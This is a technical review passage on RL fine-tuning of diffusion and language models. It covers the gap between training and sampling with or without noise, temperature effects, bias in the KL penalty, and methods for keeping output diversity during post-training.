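The experiments are more informative. Sheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO for 200 steps at three noise levels, using a sampler designed to keep the original distribution of images even when η is above 1. The table shows each model's score on the reward it was trained on.

| Training noise η | ImageReward, with noise | ImageReward, without noise | PickScore, with noise | PickScore, without noise |
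|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 21.28 | 21.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 21.33 | 21.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 21.36 | 21.10 |

The original model scored 0.32 on ImageReward and 20.69 on PickScore, so most of the improvement remained without the noise. Training at η = 1.2 gave the best results without noise. On PickScore, the model trained with the most noise scored highest when tested with noise and lowest when tested without it, as the cliff example would suggest. But the differences between noise levels are small, and the scores come with no measure of variation between runs.

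The gap also existed before fine-tuning. On a set of prompts about animals, the original model scored 0.54 on ImageReward with noise and 0.38 without it. After 200 training steps at η = 1.2, the scores were 1.03 and 0.92. Training therefore raised the score by 0.49 with noise and 0.54 without it, so the full gain remained when the noise was removed. Errors in the estimated score function and a limited number of sampling steps can explain a gap before training, and classifier-free guidance may add to it by changing the velocity.

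The paper's conclusion that reward gaps consistently narrow during training doesn't hold for every reward. In a longer run on PickScore, the ImageReward gap fell from 0.160 to 0.020 by step 1,400, while the PickScore gap varied between 0.09 and 0.18 with no clear trend. Training then collapsed, and at step 1,476 the gaps jumped to 0.56 on ImageReward and 0.91 on PickScore.

Sheng and colleagues also trained FLUX with MixGRPO, which adds noise at only some of the steps, so there is less noise to remove. The gap approached zero, and at η = 1.2 the images made without noise scored higher on ImageReward than those made with it.

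A developer can avoid switching samplers after training by using ODE sampling during training too. DiffusionNFT and *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) both allow this. Neighbor GRPO gives each image in a group a slightly different starting noise. To get the probabilities GRPO needs, it treats generation as a choice among the neighboring paths, with probabilities based on the distances between them.

### How starting noise can bias a KL penalty

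A KL penalty of weight b is meant to multiply each image's original probability by exp(reward / b) and rescale the results. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that an image generator can miss this target even with perfect training. The usual penalty adds up how far each denoising step departs from the original model's step. Training can change those steps, but not how often the generator starts from good noise.

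Suppose there are only two equally likely starting noises, A and B, and every image shows either a black dog or a white dog. The original model draws each color half the time overall. White dogs earn a higher reward, and exp(reward difference / b) is 4, so the intended result is 80% white dogs. The penalty along the path instead multiplies the odds of a white dog by 4 separately for each starting noise.

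| White dogs before training, from A and B | White dogs after training, from A and B | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 0% and 100% | 50% |
| 10% and 90% | 31% and 97% | 64% |
| 50% and 50% | 80% and 80% | 80% |

In the first row, the starting noise fixes the image, as it does in ODE sampling, and the penalty prevents any change. In the last row, the starting noise has no influence, and training reaches the target. In the rows between, the model produces too few white dogs because it can't use B more often than A. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias. A language model doesn't have this problem because it has no starting noise.

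Sheng and colleagues analyze a different penalty, which compares only the final distributions of images. With that penalty, the optimum in the example is 80% white dogs in every row. For instance, the model could draw white dogs 60% of the time from A and always from B. The penalty on final images is never larger than the penalty along the path, because two models can produce the same images by different steps.

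A developer can't compute a KL penalty on final images exactly for a real diffusion model, because the probability of a finished image is too hard to calculate. Such a penalty also doesn't constrain the half-finished images, so it doesn't ensure that SDE and ODE sampling agree after training. The DDPO objective in Sheng and colleagues' paper has no KL penalty.

### Training with enough noise to forget the start

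Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias by training with a "memoryless" noise schedule, which makes the finished image independent of the starting noise. For a straight-line flow model, the schedule is

σ = √(2t / (1 − t))

This is Flow-GRPO's formula with a = 1.41, or η = 1 on Sheng and colleagues' scale. The difference from the usual a = 0.7 is large while the layout is forming. If the predicted clean image stays fixed, PRECISE's formula implies that the sampler keeps 4% of the earlier noise between t = 0.96 and t = 0.5 at a = 1.41, compared with 46% at a = 0.7.

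The memoryless schedule also makes it safe to remove the noise after training. With this schedule, denoising is statistically the same as gradually adding static to finished images and running that process backward. Training with the penalty changes how often each finished image appears, but not how static would be added to it. The half-finished images are therefore still ordinary noisy versions of the finished ones, so the score formula still holds.

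Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that this is the only schedule in the family they study that lets a developer train with noise, switch to any other noise level afterward, and still get the intended distribution. The proof assumes a perfectly pretrained model and fine-tuning that reaches the optimum.

In a one-dimensional test, constant noise led to a biased distribution, while the memoryless schedule reached the target distribution. The image experiments used memoryless noise for every method, so they don't show how much bias other schedules cause in practice. The table shows what happened in these experiments when the noise was removed after training. The model learned from ImageReward with Adjoint Matching, which uses the gradient of the reward instead of comparing images in a group.

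| Model and sampler | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with noise | 24.15 | 17.25 | 16.19 |
| Before training, without noise | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 |
| After training, with noise | 30.62 | 19.50 | 24.95 |
| After training, without noise | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 |

After training, removing the noise raised two scores and slightly lowered the third. The original model did better without noise on all three, whereas Sheng and colleagues' original model did better with it. The effect of removing noise therefore depends on the model and sampler as well as the training.

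### Running a language model at another temperature

Lowering a language model's temperature prevents mistakes when the right token is the most likely one, but it can also make the model repeat a bad choice. Suppose a model starts with method A 40% of the time and with B and C 30% of the time each. Method A succeeds in half of its attempts, and the other two succeed in 90%. Ordinary sampling then succeeds 74% of the time, but greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, always chooses A and succeeds only 50% of the time. Further training would make A less likely, but a run may end before B or C overtakes it.

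Training that samples and updates at one temperature directly improves the model only at that temperature, but the improvement often carries over to others. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models with GRPO and sampled 64 answers per test problem at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Before training, a higher temperature made a 1.5-billion-parameter model less reliable on easy problems and slightly better on hard ones. After training, its success rates were nearly the same at every temperature, an effect the paper calls "temperature distillation."

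In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO at a temperature of 1.0 and tested them over a wider range of temperatures. The table gives the models' accuracy on MATH500.

| Model | Tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.6 | Tested at 1.0 | Tested at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 52.4% | 46.8% | 32.8% | 0.4% |
| 7B, 8 rollouts per prompt | 66.8% | 68.4% | 73.8% | 0.4% |
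| 7B, 16 rollouts per prompt | 73.0% | 79.2% | 75.0% | 10.6% |
| 32B, 8 rollouts per prompt | 81.6% | 82.4% | 81.2% | 25.2% |

Both 7B models improved most at the training temperature, by about 41 and 42 points. Only the one trained with 8 rollouts was also most accurate there, so a model isn't always most accurate at the temperature it was trained at. The larger model did about equally well from 0.1 to 1.0, and all three did badly at 1.5.

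Scores from single runs can be misleading here. In another check of GRPO in the same paper, test accuracy fell from about 75% to 58.4% at the last checkpoint, even though training accuracy stayed high. When Zhou and colleagues extended training to 1,000 steps, performance began to fall at high temperatures after about 400 steps and later fell at all temperatures.

Zhou and colleagues' own method avoids the failure at 1.5. It replaces the usual KL penalty with a penalty on the probability the model assigns to the prompts, and gives more weight to prompts that had high probability under the original model. With this method, the 32B model scored 83.6% at 1.0 and 80.8% at 1.5.

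### When removing all the randomness hurts

Greedy decoding can also make a model repeat itself without finishing. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) tested the same trained models with greedy decoding and at a temperature of 0.6. For Qwen2.5-Math, the average scores differed by at most 1.7 points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, they differed by 12 to 18 points because of this repetition. Greedy decoding also increased the variation between training runs from 0.4–1.0 points to 2.7–9.6.

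Reinforcement learning may not be the cause of looping at low temperatures. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found it in all the open reasoning models it tested, especially smaller ones and those trained to imitate a larger model's solutions. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy answers, while the model it learned from hardly looped. The paper attributes the looping partly to small errors that recur in similar situations. Random sampling can break the pattern, but greedy decoding repeats the same choice.

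Other trained models did better without randomness. In *Universal Reasoner* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO averaged 30.6% on mathematics with greedy decoding and 25.3% at a temperature of 0.6. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that higher temperatures often improved models trained with reinforcement learning but consistently hurt models trained only to become more certain of their own answers.

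The best temperature can also depend on how many answers the user samples. In *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), raising the test temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 on a question-answering task left a GRPO-trained model's average score for a single answer at 0.735 but raised its best-of-30 score from 0.767 to 0.788. More randomness doesn't always help, even with many attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a trained 4-billion-parameter model's pass@256 rose from 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4 to 61.4% at 0.6, then fell to 59.1% at 0.8.

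### Should the two temperatures match?

Training a model at the temperature it will later run at does not always work best, which suggests that models don't become strongly specialized to their training temperature. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, by Liu and colleagues, compared three training temperatures and ran every test at 0.6, yet training at 0.6 gave the worst results. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared training at 0.6 and 1.0, testing both models at 0.6 on AIME 2025. The model trained at 0.6 learned more slowly, even with a control to keep entropy from collapsing.

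The benefit of exploring at a higher temperature therefore outweighed any harm from changing the temperature afterward. This may be partly because training makes models more robust to randomness. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) found that coding models could tolerate higher temperatures as training went on, and that starting at a low temperature and raising it later worked better than using a high temperature from the start.

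The AceReason and Skywork comparisons didn't also test the trained models at temperature 1.0, so they don't show whether a model trained at 1.0 would do even better when tested at 1.0. To find out, researchers would have to train models at several temperatures and test each model at every one of those temperatures.

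## How much variety is lost, and can noise during training preserve it?

Raising the temperature of a trained model can vary its wording without bringing back the kinds of answers that training removed. Researchers need to measure variety in the outputs themselves to find out which kinds are missing.

### Measuring variety

A common measure of variety in images is the average distance between pictures made from the same prompt. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a program compares every pair of lists. Many researchers use DreamSim, a network tuned to match people's judgments of which images look alike. Sentence embeddings allow the same comparison for text, since two answers with the same meaning should get similar lists. The Vendi score turns such comparisons into an effective number of different outputs, so 16 identical answers score 1 and 16 unrelated ones score 16.

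Some problems allow a direct count. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, introduce ModeBench, a set of problems with several right answers. Its checker reports whether an answer is right and which solution it uses. They warn that the number of distinct solutions in k samples rises with accuracy, as pass@k does. Their own measure is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions:

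1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. The table compares two made-up models that can solve a problem by either of two methods.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 20% | 95% |
| Split between the two methods | 50% and 50% | 90% and 10% |
| Pass@8 | 83% | nearly 100% |
| Distinct solutions in 8 samples, on average | 1.14 | 1.55 |
| Chance that two correct answers differ | 50% | 18% |

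Model B finds more solutions in eight samples only because it is right more often.

A model can lose methods without any drop in its token entropy. A model that always solves equations by substitution but varies its linking words can have ten times the token entropy of one that uses two methods equally often. Yet the chance that two answers use different methods is zero for the first model and 50% for the second.

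Embedding distances also miss some losses of variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined the emotional arcs and openings of stories and found that both became more uniform, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

### Nearly identical pictures from different noise

In the Flow-GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on PickScore without a KL penalty. The images converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Image quality scores did not reflect this loss of variety. With the penalty, the model kept its variety and reached nearly the same PickScore. The evidence for the collapse comes from sample images rather than a measurement of diversity.

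A collapse like this also weakens exploration, because different starting noise no longer gives GRPO different kinds of image to compare.

### Rewarding rare kinds of image

*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) changes both the reward and the penalty. It groups each prompt's images into clusters by visual similarity, measured with DreamSim distances. It adds a bonus to each image's quality score, proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of images for the prompt and n is the number in the cluster. With 24 images, the square root is 2.4 for an image in a cluster of four and 1.1 for one in a cluster of 20. The bonus does not depend on quality, so an ugly but unusual image also gets a large bonus.

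DiverseGRPO reports that the first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66% of the measured change in diversity. The usual KL penalty is weakest in those early steps, while the layout is forming, because it is divided by the variance of the step noise, which is largest then. DiverseGRPO removes the division and penalizes only the first four steps.

At about equal image quality, DiverseGRPO's DreamSim distance was 14% to 19% higher than Flow-GRPO's in three setups. For SD3.5-M trained on PickScore, it was 0.152, compared with 0.128 for Flow-GRPO. Combining the bonus with the early penalty produced more variety than the early penalty alone. However, the Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, because the penalty slowed learning too much for a fair comparison of quality. The results therefore don't show whether DiverseGRPO beats an ordinary KL penalty given enough training time. They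 also omit the original model's DreamSim distance, so it is unknown how much of the loss of variety DiverseGRPO prevented.

### DRIFT

*Beyond the Dirac Delta*, by Liu and colleagues, includes the original models and a KL penalty in its comparison. Its method, DRIFT, makes three changes to GRPO:

- It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half that look most alike.
- It adds random noise to the prompt's embedding while generating training images. The noise is strongest in the early denoising steps and then fades.
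- It rewards each image for its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group, up to a cap. The cap limits how much a ruined image can earn by looking different.

The table shows results after training on PickScore. The reward is PickScore rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | SD 1.5, DreamSim | SD 1.5, reward | SD3.5-M, DreamSim | SD3.5-M, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.748 | 0.27 | 0.647 | 0.17 |
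| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.59 | 0.376 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.55 | 0.401 | 0.74 |
| GARDO | 0.457 | 0.62 | 0.444 | 0.85 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 0.65 | 0.440 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.92 | 0.469 | 0.91 |

By this measure, GRPO reduced variety by 49% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 42% in SD3.5-M, while DRIFT reduced it by 24% and 28%. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO prevented only about a tenth of the reduction. That is a much weaker effect than the Flow-GRPO paper describes, but the penalty's weight here was 0.001, which is small.

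DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances, so the other measures are a fairer test of variety. One is recall, the share of the original model's range of images that the trained model still covers. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, recall was 0.297 for DRIFT, 0.295 for GRPO with the KL penalty and 0.199 for GRPO alone. The Vendi scores, in the same order, were 44.9, 43.7 and 36.9, compared with 79.0 before training. On these measures DRIFT kept about as much variety as GRPO with the KL penalty, while reaching a far higher reward. On SD3.5-M, DRIFT's recall was twice that of GRPO with the KL penalty, but still only 0.17.

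DRIFT preserves variety by training on the candidate images that look most alike. These images still differ in reward, so the method does not contradict the ExploreNet experiments, in which the model learned almost nothing from images with the most similar rewards. With 16 candidates per prompt, training on the eight most alike gave more variety than training on all 16 (a DreamSim distance of 0.58 versus 0.47) and a higher reward (0.73 versus 0.54). Generating and comparing the extra candidates made training 28% slower than it was without the selection step.

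The diversity reward can change which policy is best, although the paper offers a proof that it can't. The proof leaves out the last step of generating the image. Summed over all the steps, the diversity reward equals a constant times the finished image's distance from the others, so it can change which image scores highest. For example, an image with a reward of 0.85 and a diversity bonus of 0.10 beats one with a reward of 0.90 and no bonus. If the proof were correct, the diversity reward couldn't change the goal of training and would only delay the collapse.

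### Prompt noise during training and at test time

Liu and colleagues tested the prompt noise by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with and without it, then generating test images from each model with and without it. Noise during training raised diversity, and the gain remained when they turned the noise off for testing. Adding the noise only at test time made no noticeable difference.

The next table gives the gains over GRPO from prompt noise and from DRIFT's other changes. Diversity gains are measured between models with about the same reward, and reward gains between models with about the same DreamSim distance.

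| Added to GRPO | DreamSim | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt noise | +9% | +5% | +3% | +11% |
| Selecting similar images | +24% | +7% | +8% | +46% |
| Diversity reward | +50% | +49% | +22% | +55% |
| Diversity reward and prompt noise | +60% | +26% | +18% | +81% |
| All three | +84% | +50% | +31% | +127% |

Prompt noise helped least of the three. Adding it to the diversity reward increased DreamSim distance but reduced the gains in recall and Vendi score.

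Comparing the runs at the same reward is more informative than comparing them after the same number of steps. If noise only slowed training, the noisy run would have the same diversity as the other run at each level of reward, but would get there later. It had more diversity at the same reward, so noise changed the relationship between reward and diversity during training. The experiment doesn't show whether the two runs would eventually reach the same reward and diversity.

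Noise at test time probably failed because the collapsed model still produced the same picture when the prompt was slightly altered. The same paper also tested CADS, a method that adds noise to the prompt only when generating images and needs no reinforcement learning. CADS raised DreamSim distance from the original model's 0.748 to 0.781, but lowered the reward from 0.27 to 0.23. This suggests that test-time noise can add variety when the model still has some. The four-way test used only one model, one reward and one fairly low noise level, so stronger noise might have had an effect.

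Language models show a similar pattern. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions kept giving answers with similar meanings even at high temperatures. However, d'Aliberti and colleagues found more solutions by raising the temperature at test time, though this sometimes reduced accuracy.

### Where language models lose variety

Much of a language model's variety can disappear before reinforcement learning begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarization and story writing.

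The Think version first went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on a broader mix of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty. RL-Zero had only reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in semantic distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

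| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | None |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | None |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for about 8% of the variety Instruct lost and none of what Think lost, so more exploration noise at that stage could have preserved little of it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also attributes the narrowing of model outputs to supervised fine-tuning, and finds that the effect is stronger in larger models.

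Some large losses don't show in the averages. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. RL-Zero's high figure also includes variety among wrong answers, since its versions got only 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions right on one attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues found that answers converged in meaning while their wording stayed varied. On a story-writing task, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Making Think answer without reasoning didn't restore the variety, and it lowered accuracy on hard tasks. The study measured only final answers, so it would miss a loss of different approaches within the reasoning.

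### Counting the solutions that disappear

Reinforcement learning appears to reduce variety more when solutions are counted directly. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, and the chance that two correct answers differed fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with one of the algorithms.

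Strong models can also produce little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 hard graph-coloring problems eight times each and was right every time, but found only 1.16 different colorings per problem on average. With 512 attempts per problem, the number of different solutions found leveled off far below the number that exist.

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point in an answer where solutions disappear. They used Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to make a target number from a few given numbers, because a program can list every solution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, the method GRPO was adapted from, and sampled 320 answers per puzzle.

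| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training first uncovered solutions, partly because the base model rarely wrote answers in a valid format, and then lost most of them again.

Most of the loss happened at the opening move, the first number and operation. The log probability per token of known solutions fell about 16 times as much before the first calculation as after it. When Zhou and Li supplied an opening that the trained model seldom chose, its success rate with that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model could still carry out many of these solutions but now rarely started them.

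This suggests that extra randomness would be most useful in the first few tokens, as in annealed decoding. Raising the temperature for the whole answer lowered pass@1. Blending some of the trained model's layers with their weights from step 50 instead let it find 37% more of the solutions with no loss of pass@1.

### Preserving rare solutions and training for pass@k

D'Aliberti and colleagues propose Re:Max, which stores one correct example of every solution found for a training problem. It regularly trains the model on these examples with equal weight, so the model practices rare solutions as much as common ones. Across three model sizes and five kinds of problem, this kind of replay raised pass@8 and the variety of correct answers. In tests on the smallest model, it also did better overall than eight other methods, including replay that favored frequent solutions. Extra practice on old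 answers therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Replay needs no extra rollouts, but each visit to a prompt adds an update on up to 16 stored answers. It also needs a checker that can tell solutions apart, which is hard to build for essays, and it can't store a solution that no rollout has found.

Other methods change the reward for rare answers. The unlikeliness reward of He and colleagues helped a model prove more theorems but slightly lowered pass@1. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which makes an outcome's probability proportional to its reward. An answer with half the reward of the best one would then still appear half as often, which may be too often. Their method no longer needs a KL penalty to prevent collapse, so they suggest using one to pull the result toward the original model.

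A developer can also train for pass@k by rewarding a set of k answers when at least one is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is the ordinary gradient of p multiplied by

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

With k = 8, this multiplier is 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems, which should help prevent the kind of neglect that lowers pass@256. But pass@1 improves slowly on problems the model already solves some of the time.

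Pass@k training does not directly reward a second method, because its formula depends only on the total chance of success. A model that always solves the equations by substitution already has a perfect pass@k. Narrowing should slow once a problem becomes easy, since the updates from that problem shrink, but nothing restores a method the model has already lost.

### More noise, a diversity reward or a KL penalty?

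Suppose a reward model gives black dogs 0.90 and white dogs 0.85 for no good reason. Without a remedy, the optimum is all black dogs. Now add a diversity reward equal to a weight w times the share of dogs of the other color. If a fraction p of the dogs are black, the two colors earn the same total when

0.90 + w(1 − p) = 0.85 + wp

which gives p = 0.5 + 0.025/w. If this comes out above 1, all the dogs are black. The table shows where each remedy leads if training runs to its end, for two different original models.

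| Remedy | Black dogs, if 50% originally | Black dogs, if 90% originally |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | 100% | 100% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.04 | 78% | 97% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Diversity reward, weight 0.1 | 75% | 75% |
| Diversity reward, weight 0.04 | 100% | 100% |
| Reward divided by frequency | 51% | 51% |

More noise can delay the loss of variety but not prevent it, and DRIFT's prompt noise may have worked by delaying it. Noise can still help the other remedies, because a diversity reward or a replay buffer can preserve only behaviors that have appeared in a rollout.

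A KL penalty changes the optimum but preserves any imbalance from the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty leaves every answer with a nonzero probability, and concludes that this prevents mode collapse. But when the penalty's weight is low, that probability can be too small to matter.

A diversity reward can correct an imbalance in the original model if its weight is large enough to outweigh the differences in reward. It also requires a measure of difference, which the model can learn to exploit. DRIFT's larger gains on DreamSim than on most of the other measures may be a mild case of this.

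### When less variety is better

When a question has one right answer, a model that gives it every time has less variety but has improved. To separate this improvement from a real loss, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in variety among all answers with the fall among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the fall remained among correct answers, so nearly all of it came from removing mistakes. The share that remained was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions about format.

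Having different ways to reach the same right answer is still useful when someone samples several answers and takes the most common one. Two models were each right about 49% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Voting over 16 answers added 15 points for the model with twice as much variety among its correct solutions, and 7 points for the other. Voting added only 0.4 points for Think on GSM8K, where it was already right 93% of the time.

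Narrowing also makes a model consistently wrong if it settles on a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting lowered the score of every model, because the most common answer was often the misconception.
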